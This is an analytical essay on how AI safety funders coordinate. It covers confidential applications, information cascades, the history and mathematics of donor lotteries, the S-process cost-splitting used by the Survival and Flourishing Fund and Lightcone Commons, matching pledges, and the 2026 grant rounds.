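Some people need funding but cannot apply in public, such as a researcher who has not told their employer that they want to leave. The Long-Term Future Fund made public reports optional for its grantees, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues noted in *July 2021*. Of the 327 grantees covered by a later report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 52 asked the fund not to describe their grants publicly. These grants were worth $1.41 million, about 11 percent of the money recommended. Such requests may explain some of the gaps in the EA Funds database.

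Funders can share applications with each other without publishing them. Lightcone Commons asks new funders to agree on how to treat applicants' information and lets evaluators restrict who reads their assessments. grantmaking.ai first promised to make all applications, reviews and decisions public, but by the time its round opened, applicants could keep sensitive details private and funders could request access to reviewers' private comments. Sharing only within a group protects applicants better than publishing does, but it leaves small donors outside the group with little information. Competition law may also limit what funders can tell each other.

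Refusals are harder to share than grants because they can damage an applicant's reputation. If one funder turns down a project for lack of time, the next may think the project has a serious flaw. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) shows that this inference can be weak. The programme funded 42 of 654 applications, and its organizer wrote that many of the others had great ideas. It turned some down because they were too hard to evaluate in enough depth, some because of complicated conflicts of interest, and some because there was not enough money. A funder could prevent much of the harm by recording why it refused an application, though applicants might still prefer that nobody know about the refusal.

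The Long-Term Future Fund published fictionalized versions of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, so donors could see roughly what more money would pay for without the fund identifying anyone. But other grantmakers could not use the list to find projects that still needed money.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, separates his opinions from the application process. He recommends organizations in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* without saying which of them applied, and he includes some that did not. He also removes any organization that asks to be left out.

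The grantmaking.ai team acknowledged that public criticism could harm people and projects, that low-quality reviews could steer money toward harmful work, and that applicants might turn the site into a popularity contest. It thought these problems were manageable and was considering showing negative comments only to verified funders. That would spare applicants public embarrassment, but funders could still copy one another's judgments.

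### When funders copy each other

Learning from another funder's decision is often sensible, but it causes problems when later funders treat each refusal as a separate judgment, even though some earlier funders were only following others. Economists call this an *information cascade*.

Suppose half of all projects are good and each funder's own investigation reaches the right verdict 70 percent of the time. Funders decide one after another and can see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a funder follows its own investigation. A cascade can then begin like this:

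1. The first funder investigates a good project, wrongly concludes that it is bad, and refuses.
2. The second funder makes the same mistake and also refuses.
3. The third funder's investigation is favorable, but two refusals outweigh it. The chance that the project is good now appears to be only 30 percent, so this funder refuses too.
4. The fourth funder sees three refusals, although the third added no information. It refuses whatever its own investigation finds, and so does every funder after it.

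The first two funders both refuse a good project 9 percent of the time (0.3²), and the project then gets no funding, however many others it approaches. If five funders investigated without knowing each other's decisions, all five would refuse a good project only about 1 time in 400 (0.3⁵).

Independent decisions also make it more likely that a bad project gets funded. With five independent funders, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one will fund it. When they decide in sequence and see earlier decisions, the chance is 51 percent, because two correct refusals at the start lead everyone else to refuse. Copying earlier decisions is therefore more dangerous for a small research grant, where a mistake wastes $30,000, than for a project that could do serious damage.

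Funders can weaken a cascade by sharing their reasons. If the third funder knew that the first two had refused for lack of staff time, it would have no reason to doubt its own investigation. Lightcone Commons encourages evaluators to show each other their assessments and argue about them, and gives no funder a veto over another's grants. But a detailed evaluation can seem more reliable than it is. Mowshowitz wrote that he could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on heuristics, even though he worked far more hours than required.

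Nobody seems to have measured how often AI safety funders copy each other, but they do not always do so. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* says that its team, then working through the Long-Term Future Fund, was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders were skeptical of such work. The team made the grant partly to find out whether videos could be useful, and other funders could also learn from the result.

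A commenter on the grantmaking.ai round proposed measuring copying among reviewers by collecting each reviewer's opinion privately, then seeing how it changes after they read the discussion. The team replied that it had considered hiding reviews and scores from the other reviewers but decided against it for that round.

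## Donor lotteries

Shared records are most useful to donors who have time to study them and can ask a foundation about its plans. Someone with $1,000 to give rarely has that time or access. In a *donor lottery*, small donors pool their money and pick one of themselves at random to direct all of it. Each donor's chance of winning equals their share of the pool.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a donor has $1,000 and would need 40 hours of research to choose a project well. The donor can give directly or enter a lottery with a $100,000 pool.

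| | Giving directly | Entering the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the project | 100% | 1% |
| Sum directed by whoever chooses | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected sum directed | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected hours of research | 40 | 0.4 |

The lottery leaves the expected sum unchanged and cuts the expected research time by 99 percent. If the donor could instead earn and give away $50 an hour, 40 hours of research costs $2,000. To be worth the time, the research would have to triple the good done per dollar for a $1,000 gift, but only increase it by 2 percent for a $100,000 grant.

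A winner can also fund things that a small donor cannot. A gift of $1,000 will not create a research post, but $100,000 might pay for one for a year. Charity staff have more reason to answer a winner's questions, and the winner can invite proposals.

These gains depend on the entrant being indifferent to risk, so that they value a 1 percent chance of directing $100,000 as much as directing $1,000 for certain. This is reasonable if the whole pool is small compared with what the field could use, but not if the entrant mainly supports one small group. Carl Shulman, who proposed donor lotteries in 2016, gave the example of a donor with $10,000 for an organization whose budget is $50,000. The organization might much prefer the $10,000 to a 10 percent chance of $100,000. If the value of its work grows with the logarithm of its budget, the certain gift is worth ln(60/50), or 0.18, and the gamble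 is worth 0.1 × ln(150/50), or 0.11. The lottery would lose about 40 percent of the gift's value unless the winner gave part of the money somewhere better. Shulman suggested that supporters of such a group could hold a lottery among themselves.

A donor lottery is also useful only if the winner does something with the larger sum that a small donor would not have done. Giving What We Can, which used to run the lotteries, advised people to enter only if they, or someone they trusted, would probably spend extra time on the decision after winning. The lottery changes almost nothing for a donor who is certain to give to the same large charity either way.

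### From 2016 to the last draw

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed to back the first lottery from his donor-advised fund. He originally promised a pot of $100,000, less a 1 percent fee for his risk. By the closing date, 18 people had put in a total of $45,650. Christiano reduced the pot to that amount, which guaranteed that one of them would win, and dropped the fee. Six of the 18 worked for GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. Hoffman, the critic of GiveWell, put in $100, mostly as a gesture of support.

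Each entrant received a range of numbers sized in proportion to their contribution. At noon Pacific time on January 15, 2017, the organizers took the winning number from a public source of random numbers run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The number fell about 5 percent of the way up the full range. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who had contributed $5,050, held the lowest 11 percent and won.

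Christiano's fund did not accept contributions below $5,000, which made it awkward for small donors to join. The organizers solved this by deliberately arranging funging at a rate of 1. An entrant gave to a charity that Christiano already supported, and Christiano reduced his own donation to it by the same amount and added that money to the pot.

Shulman and Christiano then asked the Centre for Effective Altruism to run the next lottery. The Centre supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and time. EA Funds and then Giving What We Can ran later lotteries, according to the EA Forum's *Donor lotteries*.

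These later lotteries usually had a pot of fixed size and a guarantor, which held any unsold tickets. In an example from Giving What We Can's *Donor Lotteries In Depth*, three donors contribute a total of $60,000 toward a $100,000 pot. There is a 60 percent chance that one of them wins, in which case the guarantor adds the remaining $40,000. Otherwise the guarantor wins and decides how to use the donors' $60,000. On average the guarantor breaks even (0.6 × $40,000 = 0.4 × $60,000), but it must be able to afford a loss. If more than $100,000 comes in, a second pot opens, so each donor's odds stay the same.

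Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* lists 16 draws from January 2018 to January 2025. The largest pots were $2 million each, in January 2022 and January 2023. The guarantor then withdrew, for reasons Giving What We Can said were unrelated to the lottery itself, and the next pot was only $100,000. Giving What We Can announced that 21 donors had contributed $108,577.65 toward a $200,000 pot in the last draw, on January 29, 2025. Together they had a 54 percent chance of winning, and one of them won and stayed anonymous.

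Giving What We Can dropped the lottery in April 2025 to concentrate on its pledge, in which people promise to give away part of their income. Its *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) reports total winnings of $4.7 million since 2018. The 16 listed pots add up to $7.4 million, and guarantors probably won most of the difference, as one did with a $100,000 pot in January 2019. Giving What We Can offered its software to a successor and held early talks with EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Those two have since merged, according to the Centre's *Building sustainable momentum*, but no new lottery appears to have followed.

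Donors in 2026 would therefore probably have to organize their own lotteries. Two people who trust each other can do this simply. In 2017 Christiano publicly promised the writer Michael Nielsen $60,000 to donate as Nielsen chose if a random number generated at a stated time fell in the lowest 1 percent of its range. A fair price for that chance would be $600.

### What the winners funded

Telleen-Lawton took more than three years to give away his winnings. He gave $25,000 to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, which used it to hire its first full-time employee. His *Donor Lottery Debrief* (2020) estimates that the group would otherwise have needed at least eight more months to hire anyone. That estimate rests on conversations with one of the group's leaders, so both the donor and the source had reason to think well of the grant. The group later helped organize a summer school on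 AI alignment and a research programme on AI safety.

He gave the remaining $23,500 to Epidemic Forecasting, a project that made Covid-19 forecasts for governments and other decision makers. The project had to decide immediately how many people to hire, and he thought institutional funders might take much longer to commit.

Telleen-Lawton wrote that with $5,000 he would have spent a couple of hours choosing among organizations he already knew. With $46,000 he looked for projects that would act differently because of his money. This slowed him down, because he was no longer content to support well-known groups that already seemed to be getting what they needed from Open Philanthropy and others. He thought his biggest mistake was probably not telling more people that he had money to give. Neither recipient knew he was looking until he or a friend found them. He estimated that he had lost at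 least $5,000 by not investing the money properly while he searched.

Adam Gleave won $100,000 in the next lottery. He wrote *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018) mainly for other donors, because several of the organizations he had chosen still had substantial funding gaps.

Ross Rheingans-Yoo won $500,000 in January 2019. *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1* (Rheingans-Yoo, 2020) describes two grants to the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to animal products. The decisions on this first set of grants were mostly complete by February 2020, a year after the draw. *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 2* describes a second set, which went to neglected responses to Covid-19.

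Of the grants by Telleen-Lawton and Rheingans-Yoo, only the Czech one has a clear, though indirect, connection to AI safety. This is unsurprising because the lotteries were open to donors interested in any cause. Nobody seems to have compared winners' grants with what the entrants would have supported on their own, so the evidence that winners choose better comes mostly from the winners' own impressions.

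Rheingans-Yoo had entered anonymously but decided to publish because openness seemed good for the movement, according to the first report. Others worried that detailed reports would become an obligation. *Should donor lottery winners write reports* describes an entrant who disliked the prospect of public scrutiny and suspected it would deter others from entering. Another donor praised Gleave's report but feared that, if it became the standard, winners would avoid grants they could justify only with private information. Giving What We Can encouraged winners to explain their grants but didn't require it, and published the grants whether or not they did.

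### What a lottery does for coordination

A donor lottery replaces many small donors with one larger one. The 18 people in the first lottery contributed about $2,500 each on average. A foundation would have been very unlikely to discuss its plans with all of them, but it might well talk to one person with $45,650. Shulman listed negotiating with other large donors about funging as one thing a winner could do.

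A lottery also stops the entrants from funding the same gap as each other. If the five funders who were choosing at random among five equal gaps hold a lottery instead, the winner has enough money to fill all five and can see which ones are already covered. The lottery coordinates only its entrants, so the winner can still choose a gap that a foundation is about to fill.

A lottery also doesn't stop a foundation from offsetting the winner's grant. With the values used earlier, the winner's dollar and a small donor's dollar are both worth 10 − 4f, where f is the funging rate.

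A donor lottery may raise the funging rate, because a foundation that overlooks a few gifts of $1,000 is likely to notice one of $100,000. The winner can try to lower the rate by asking the foundation what it intends to do and looking for projects that it cannot support or will reach too late. But a winner who reveals a plan to give $100,000 when asking then faces the giver's dilemma, which hardly affects someone with $1,000.

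All donor lottery winnings since 2018 come to about a quarter of 1 percent of what the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. The newly rich employees of AI companies would gain less from entering than small donors do. Shulman suggested that small donors use lotteries to reach between $50,000 and $500,000, and an employee with $1 million to give already has more than that.

### Objections

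One commenter on *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery* worried that if someone asked where they donate, describing a complicated lottery that might fund a cause they think ineffective could confuse newcomers or make them suspect a swindle. Entrants can ease this worry by making some donations directly, which gives them a simple example to talk about. Giving What We Can also recommended this, but to keep entrants engaged with donation opportunities. Another critic thought the idea appealed to people because it was clever and unusual, and that the time everyone spent on it was wasted. The first lottery served 18 people and took three or four hours of Christiano's time, plus whatever time Shulman and the entrants spent on it.

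The second critic also disliked letting a stranger with different values direct the money, and imagined it going to the Ku Klux Klan. The rules would have prevented that, since the charity holding the money had the final say on every grant, but less extreme disagreements are common. Shulman replied that an entrant does not, on average, transfer any money to the other entrants' causes. If ten people each put in $10,000, each has a 90 percent chance of losing $10,000 to someone else's choice and a 10 percent chance of directing $90,000 that belonged to the others, so the expected loss and expected gain are both $9,000. Hoffman suggested entering only if the gamble would still be worth taking if all the other entrants wanted to spend the pot on a sports car.

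The reply fails if other entrants would fund something harmful and could do it more effectively with a larger sum. For example, a donor who wants to halt advanced AI development might reasonably refuse to pool money with people who would use $100,000 to start a lab that speeds it up.

A comment on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* raised the separate concern that one winner might allocate the money worse than many donors choosing separately. If each donor would choose the same project with or without the lottery, each project still gets the same amount on average. But separate donors spread their money out, and some know about small local opportunities that a single winner would miss. The winner's extra research could make up for this, but nobody has measured how much it improves the choice.

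Delegation is a more serious alternative to the lottery. One skeptic calculated that GiveWell's staff could spend at least 400 times as long deciding where to give as a lottery winner who spent 40 hours on it, and asked why anyone would choose a decision-maker at random when they could choose the most competent one. Holden Karnofsky supported lotteries, but he thought that donors who had a trusted, knowledgeable person in mind could better get the same benefits by handing that person the money. A donor can also delegate to a large funder by arranging for it to offset the gift.

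Christiano answered that donors disagree about who is most competent, and that even Open Philanthropy's staff made personal donations to different causes. A winner only has to find one opportunity or adviser better than their current choice, not outwork GiveWell. Choosing an adviser also takes research, and the winner can still delegate the whole pot.

Delegation is simpler than a lottery, and at least as good, for a donor who already knows whom to trust. Small AI safety donors may find it harder to know whom to trust now that the Long-Term Future Fund has closed. A lottery winner could investigate the fund's successor on behalf of the whole pool. Without a lottery, each small donor must investigate the successor alone or trust it without checking.

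## Splitting the cost by ranked preferences: the S-process

Donors with larger sums can share the work of choosing projects and still control their own money. In the *S-process*, funders and evaluators state how much they value additional funding for each project, and software divides the cost among the funders. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, helped develop it for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has used it since 2019, and Lightcone Commons began using a version in 2026.

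### How the software divides the money

For each project, an evaluator estimates how much good the first dollar would do and how quickly the value of further dollars falls as the project receives more. Suppose an evaluator, Ann, thinks the first dollar to a lab does 10 units of good, and that every $100,000 the lab receives lowers the value of its next dollar by 2. She thinks the first dollar to a training course does 8 units of good, and that the value of further dollars falls at the same rate. With $300,000 to direct on her own, she would give the lab $100,000, which lowers the value of its next dollar to 8, and then divide the remaining $200,000 equally between the two. In total, the lab would get $200,000 and the course $100,000.

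Ben also has $300,000. He agrees with Ann about the lab, but his second choice is a policy group, which he values as much as she values the course. If they did not know about each other, the lab would get $400,000, and its last dollar would do only 2 units of good. The course and the policy group would get $100,000 each, and another dollar to either would do 6 units.

In the S-process they take turns, as Mowshowitz explains. On each turn, one of them gives a small amount to the project they value most, after allowing for everything it has received so far:

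1. Both give to the lab until it has $100,000 and its next dollar does 8 units of good.
2. Ann then divides her money between the lab and the course, and Ben divides his between the lab and the policy group. All three grants grow at the same pace.
3. The money runs out when the lab has $266,667 and the other two projects have $166,667 each. Another dollar to any of them would do about 4.7 units of good.

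Evaluators don't vote, so a project that only one of them likes can still get that evaluator's money. This helps unusual projects but also some bad ones. As with funders who decide independently, having more evaluators makes it more likely that one of them will mistake a bad project for a good one. But that evaluator can spend only their own share of the money on it, and the others can argue against it before the round ends.

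Funders can rank projects themselves, or they can rank evaluators and let them choose. Lightcone Commons gives the example of a funder who trusts Alice's judgment most. The funder backs Alice until her next recommendation looks only as good as Bob's, then backs both until their next recommendations look only as good as Carol's. Evaluators with more money to direct have to go further down their lists, so each additional dollar they direct does less good.

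### Two funders and one project

When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. Suppose funder A has a $10 million budget and wants a project to receive up to $100,000, while funder B has a $5 million budget and wants it to receive up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so A pays $66,667 and B pays $33,333. B then pays the other $50,000 alone, for a total of $83,333.

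If B raised its budget to $10 million, the two would share the first $100,000 equally, and the software would recalculate every other grant in the round at the same time.

The same rule applies when funders back evaluators. Suppose A and B both want Alice to direct $3 million, so A supplies $2 million and B supplies $1 million. A also gives Bob $1 million to direct. Alice and Bob both want a lab to receive $400,000, and they split it three to one. Alice's $300,000 includes $200,000 from A and $100,000 from B, while Bob's $100,000 comes entirely from A. A therefore pays $300,000 and B pays $100,000, even though A's overall budget is still only twice B's.

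A funder's share of the cost depends on how much money it brings to the round, not on its total wealth. A billionaire who brings $5 million pays the same as a donor who brings $5 million and has nothing else. Hoffman, who wanted Good Ventures to contribute in proportion to its means, would presumably have wanted the billionaire to pay more.

### What happens to other people's gifts

Funging still happens in an S-process round, but the software does it and the funders can see the result. Without B, A would have paid $100,000 for the project. When B joins and pays $83,333, A pays $33,333 less, so the funging rate on B's money is 0.4. If B had wanted the project to receive only $100,000, B would have paid $33,333 and A would have saved the same amount, so the funging rate would have been 1.

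The software also offsets gifts from outside the round if evaluators know about them. Suppose a donor gives the lab $60,000 shortly before Ann and Ben begin. They now see less value in giving the lab more, so they move some of their money to the course and the policy group. The lab ends up with $286,667, only $20,000 more than it would have had without the donor. The course and the policy group each gain $20,000, so the funging rate is two-thirds, even though neither evaluator set out to reduce the lab's grant.

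An outside donor can avoid this by giving after the round has closed, at least until evaluators look at the lab again the following year. The evaluators' estimates can help such a donor because they extend beyond the round's budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what evaluators would have recommended beyond Tallinn's budget, which other donors could use to find projects that the round examined but left short of money.

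### Whether honesty pays

Lightcone Commons asks evaluators to rank projects as if they were the only funder in the round. An evaluator who leaves out a good project because another funder will pay for it breaks this rule, but may gain by doing so.

Suppose B, like A, wants the project to receive only $100,000. B pays $33,333 if it ranks the project honestly, but nothing if it leaves the project out, because A then pays the full $100,000. The project gets the same amount either way, and B keeps $33,333 to spend on something else. A has an even stronger incentive to hide its interest, since doing so would save it $66,667. If both do this, the project gets nothing, so the S-process doesn't eliminate the giver's dilemma.

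B gains less than the full value of the $33,333 it frees up, because A has to take that money from another grant. Suppose, as in the giver's dilemma, that each funder values the shared project at 10 units per dollar, its own second choice at 7, and the other's second choice at 3. If B hides its interest, its own second choice gets $33,333 more and A's gets $33,333 less. B therefore gains 7 − 3 = 4 units per dollar, or about 133,000 units. If both funders had the same second choice, B would gain nothing.

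Funders on Lightcone Commons can react to each other's changes, so A can also respond, and B cannot gain by waiting until everyone else has finished. A would see its bill for the project rise from $66,667 to $100,000. If A dropped the project in protest, B would be about 567,000 units worse off by its own values than if it had been honest. Hiding therefore benefits B on average only if B thinks there is less than a 19 percent chance that A will drop the project. A may be unwilling to do so because it also likes the project.

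Repeated rounds add to the risk, because a funder that saves $33,333 this quarter may find that its partners trust its rankings less next quarter, when it wants help with a project of its own. By default, all funders and evaluators on Lightcone Commons can see evaluators' rankings, and evaluators who explain their reasoning are more likely to attract money. An evaluator who has praised a lab in writing would have trouble explaining why they left it off their list.

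Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Commons, accepts that the system is imperfect but, according to Mowshowitz, thinks it is good enough for people to participate honestly and get good results. Mowshowitz says people can game it somewhat, but "not without it being obvious". He credits SFF with getting participants to cooperate and shutting out those who try to manipulate the process, and thinks Lightcone Commons will have to do the same.

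This argument is more convincing for evaluators than for funders. A funder that chooses its own projects can leave one out without giving a reason, and nobody can tell whether it disliked the project or hoped someone else would pay. Lightcone Commons also lets evaluators skip applications outside their field, so an omission there looks less suspicious than at SFF, where everyone has to become familiar with every application.

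Funders can also bring less money to the round. If B brings $1 million and gives away its other $4 million separately, its share of the $100,000 project falls from $33,333 to $9,091. Other funders would find it hard to object, since there are many good reasons to keep some money outside a new platform.

Excluding a funder from the platform only partly punishes it, because it can still let others pay for projects it likes. But it loses access to the applications and evaluations, and has to go back to guessing what the other funders will do. Lightcone Commons bars funders who miss the payment deadline, but its published terms include no penalty for a dishonest ranking. Nobody appears to have measured how often participants in either system hide their preferences.

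### Matching pledges

In 2025, SFF introduced matching pledges, in which a funder in the round commits to match outside donations to a project, up to a limit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says the pledges are meant to bring in more donors, encourage those who want to give more, and make projects better at raising money and less dependent on SFF.

With a 2-to-1 matching pledge, an outside gift of $10,000 draws in $20,000 from the funder, a funging rate of −2. The pledge has a limit, so if other donors would have reached it anyway, the gift draws in nothing. A well-known group is more likely than a new one to have enough other donors to reach the limit.

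Tallinn has also offered to match other funders' contributions to an AI safety prize. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which maintains SFF's software, is offering between $5 million and $20 million for starting a system in which leading AI labs inspect each other for security risks. Tallinn will pay at least $5 million, plus one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5 million. The prize reaches its maximum if others contribute $10 million.

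Lightcone Commons gives matching pledges no special treatment. Habryka wanted to remove the extra code and have evaluators consider a pledge along with all the other evidence about a project's cost-effectiveness. Someone who had been through an SFF round with a matching pledge commented that SFF's software seemed to treat the match as a multiplier. The commenter preferred to leave this to evaluators, because much matching brings a project no more money than it would have received anyway.

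Suppose a dollar does 8 units of good at a lab, and an outside donor's dollar would have done 6 elsewhere. If a funder's 1-to-1 matching pledge brings the lab an outside dollar it would not otherwise have received, the funder's own dollar is worth 8 + (8 − 6), or 10 units. If only a quarter of the outside money is new to the lab, the funder's dollar is worth 8.5 units. Doubling the 8 to account for the match would give 16, which is far too high in both cases.

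The commenter also pointed out that donors could end up matching their own money. A lab might use a grant from Tallinn through SFF to unlock more of Tallinn's money through Lightcone Commons, or use a Coefficient grant to unlock money from Dustin Moskovitz. The lab would appear to have won matching support although no new donor had contributed. Habryka replied that he did not expect many people to apply for matching grants, since the concept seemed confusing, but that if they did, the platform could release money only in matching amounts.

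### The 2026 Main Round

SFF's 2026 Main Round had three tracks, each with its own evaluators. SFF planned to give the Main Track six evaluators and $10 million to $20 million, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks three evaluators and $2 million to $4 million each. The Freedom Track is for finding ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track is for finding ways to use AI to empower the disempowered. Evaluators on every track could recommend any eligible application.

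Together these estimates came to between $14 million and $28 million. The 115 grant entries on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's website in mid-November added up to $63.13 million, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz. The website's own total was $63.64 million.

The round therefore exceeded the top of its expected range by more than $35 million. Most of the excess came from Moskovitz. The estimates probably did not allow for his money, because SFF had named Tallinn as the only funder when it invited applications. But Tallinn's contribution alone was above $28 million.

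SFF has had large overruns before. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the first round of 2023 distributed $21 million after an estimate of $10 million. The round before it distributed $10 million after an estimate of $8 million, and the second round of 2023 and the main round of 2024 also exceeded the top of their estimated ranges. Donors predicting what SFF will leave unfunded would probably do better to treat its estimates as closer to a minimum.

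The 2026 grants also show how unevenly the S-process can divide costs. If Tallinn and Moskovitz had wanted to fund every project to the same level, Tallinn would have paid 54 percent of each grant, his share of the total. His actual share varied widely:

| Project | What it does | Tallinn | Moskovitz | Tallinn's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs Lightcone Commons, among other projects | $671,000 | $3,011,000 | 18% |
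| METR | Tests what AI models can do | $2,201,000 | $0 | 100% |
| PauseAI Global | Campaigns for a pause in AI development | $1,017,000 | $480,000 | 68% |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | British policy research | $1,079,000 | $3,000 | almost 100% |
| FAR.AI | Technical safety research | $104,000 | $771,000 | 12% |

Tallinn and Moskovitz both contributed to 70 of the 115 grants, and Tallinn alone funded the other 45. In some shared grants, one of them gave very little. For example, Tallinn gave a longevity research group $1,000 outright and up to $189,000 more, apparently in matching money, while Moskovitz gave it $1,168,000. The split between shared and solo grants could arise if Tallinn gave at least a little money to every evaluator Moskovitz backed, and also backed some others.

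About $9.0 million of Tallinn's total, spread over 39 grants, carries a symbol that appears to mark matching pledges. If so, some of that money depends on what other donors give. METR's total in the table includes $1,426,000 marked this way, so METR may be guaranteed only $775,000.

Tallinn gave about as much in this round as SFF distributed in its entire 2025 round ($34.92 million), so his total did not obviously shrink when Moskovitz joined. But this is weak evidence about funging, because Moskovitz's contributions may have freed Tallinn's money for other projects in the round, and outsiders don't know what Tallinn would have given alone.

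SFF also planned three themed rounds for 2026, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. In the first two, SFF is especially interested in how AI affects the subject. The third supports research on improving human abilities, partly so that people can keep pace with AI. Each round has its own evaluators and an expected $2 million to $4 million from Tallinn. SFF considers an application in only one themed round, which should prevent two themed rounds from funding the same work. SFF expected to announce the results of all three by the end of November, but as of November 16 it had announced only the Main Round's results on its website.

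### Too many applications

The evaluators had more than 200 applications to consider in 2026, after SFF filtered out those that failed to win a small preliminary grant. SFF expects each evaluator to work about 30 hours, which leaves less than nine minutes per application. If all twelve planned evaluators had kept to 30 hours, they would have allocated about $175,000 for every hour they worked.

Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four SFF rounds, consistently spends more time than this, sometimes several times more. He knew the process and many of the applicants, and still felt short of time. He complained that the procedure made evaluators return to every application several times, often in short and unproductive sessions. He wrote that nobody could keep so many projects in mind and that the process was "clearly breaking down".

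Mowshowitz also found it hard to express everything he cared about as the value of one more dollar. An evaluator has to combine a project's chance of success, its possible harms, and its need for money into a single curve. Mowshowitz doubted that this could be avoided without making the process even more complicated.

A writer Mowshowitz calls Zack published a separate critique of the process. Mowshowitz considered Zack's specific criticisms valid but thought well of the process overall. Better software, including AI tools, saved evaluators a lot of time during the round, and he expected more improvements. He also thought the projects were much better than in earlier years and would have been happy to see his choices receive vastly more money.

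The lack of time makes the grant sizes less reliable. The software can divide costs exactly according to evaluators' estimates, but it cannot correct a guess made in nine minutes. If Ann misunderstood the lab's plans, her curve for it might easily start at 7 instead of 10, and the lab would lose money to the course without anyone noticing. Other evaluators who know the lab can make up for some of these errors if they have budget left.

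### How Lightcone Commons differs

Habryka kept the basic S-process but made it less demanding and opened it to more funders. Evaluators do not have to attend meetings or study applications in subjects they know little about. Staff first read every application, rate it from one to five stars, and label its subject. Lightcone Commons expects an evaluator to spend 40 to 50 hours getting started and at least 20 to 30 hours on each quarterly round after that. Mowshowitz plans to skip most applications outside his main interests.

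This should reduce overload, but an application from an obscure field may not be read closely by any evaluator. SFF has traditionally had at least one evaluator investigate each application in a round. A commenter asked whether the staff ratings at Lightcone Commons would influence where money goes before evaluators had formed their own opinions. That seems likely if evaluators use the ratings to decide what to read.

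Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join as a funder. Habryka asks newcomers to talk to him first, partly to make sure they will treat applicants' information with care. He also asks that they see a substantial chance of distributing at least $50,000 in the coming round. A donor with $1,000 therefore can't take part, but the winner of a donor lottery might qualify. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who won the first lottery, was on the initial list of funders for about $200,000.

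Habryka estimates that a funder needs two or three hours to decide if they bring a trusted evaluator, about 10 hours to choose among the platform's evaluators, and about 50 to choose projects directly. Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money they direct and the platform takes another 3 percent, both on top of the grants, so a funder who gives $1 million through evaluators pays $50,000 in fees. Funders who give large sums get discounts.

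The evaluators' fee gives them a reason to attract funders as well as to choose good projects. An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000. The fee could encourage evaluators to write careful explanations, which help funders decide whom to trust, but it could also reward them for telling rich donors what they want to hear.

Funders cannot veto each other's grants, even when they think a project is a serious mistake. For example, a funder who wants to halt advanced AI can share the cost of a policy group with a funder who wants to speed it up, but cannot stop the other from spending the savings on a new lab. The simulation does let both see where the money would go. Lightcone Commons may refuse to send a particular grant through its own legal entities, but the funder can then pay directly.

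Habryka has more influence over the choice of evaluators. Funders can bring anyone they like, but he personally selects the others and is an evaluator himself. Two of the first seven he announced, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. If evaluators share friends and assumptions, they may make the same mistakes, which would make adding more of them less useful.

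### Tallinn's condition and the final approval

Tallinn's $10 million for the first Lightcone Commons round depended on other funders providing as much. The tentative list at launch had about $14.3 million from others, including $5 million from Moskovitz, at least $5 million from two anonymous donors, and around $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

On those figures, Tallinn's condition would have failed without Moskovitz's $5 million, because the others would have had only $9.3 million. If Tallinn had then withdrawn completely, Moskovitz's decision to keep back $5 million would have cost the round $15 million. No other funder on the list was large enough to have this effect alone. A condition like this can draw in more money, but it also makes the round more fragile. The round later grew to about $45 million, which left much more room for someone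 to drop out.

A round closes only when every funder has approved its own final grants. Among participating funders, this removes the uncertainty that led to unfilled gaps and double-filling in the earlier examples. Funders outside the platform can still pay for the same project without anyone in the round knowing.

Negotiations could also go in circles. Suppose funder A will support a project only if funder B does, to match B's commitment, while B will support it only if A does not, to fill what is left. When B joins, A joins too, so B leaves, then A leaves, and B comes back. Habryka considers such cycles very unlikely, but says that if one occurred he would arrange a compromise or, if necessary, remove a funder from the round.

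A funder could turn the need for unanimous approval into an informal veto by refusing to finish until the others dropped a grant it disliked. Habryka can remove funders, which makes this tactic risky, but he might hesitate to remove one that supplies a large part of the money.

The first round was due to announce its recommendations by about October 23, 2026, but no full list of grants appears to have followed. The $275,000 that Manifold Markets reported is therefore one of the few results known outside the platform. The available information doesn't yet show whether the lighter process led to different choices from SFF's, or how evenly the funders shared the cost.

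Applications received after August 23 go into the second round, which should produce decisions by about January 23, 2027. When a commenter complained that applicants might wait up to five months, Habryka replied that the early closing date applied only to the first round and that later waits would average about two months. He hopes to move to monthly rounds after the second one, with decisions typically taking two to three weeks. Between rounds, individual grantmakers with their own budgets can pay for urgent projects.

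## Regranting

In *regranting*, a donor gives individuals a budget and lets them choose the grants. These regrantors usually have another job in the field and make grants part-time. Lightcone Commons calls them direct grantors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls them speculators. Open Philanthropy once used the word "regranting" differently, for a $150 million programme that added money to the budgets of other foundations (Smith, Oehlsen and Berger, 2023, *Announcing the Awardees for Our $150M Regranting Challenge*).

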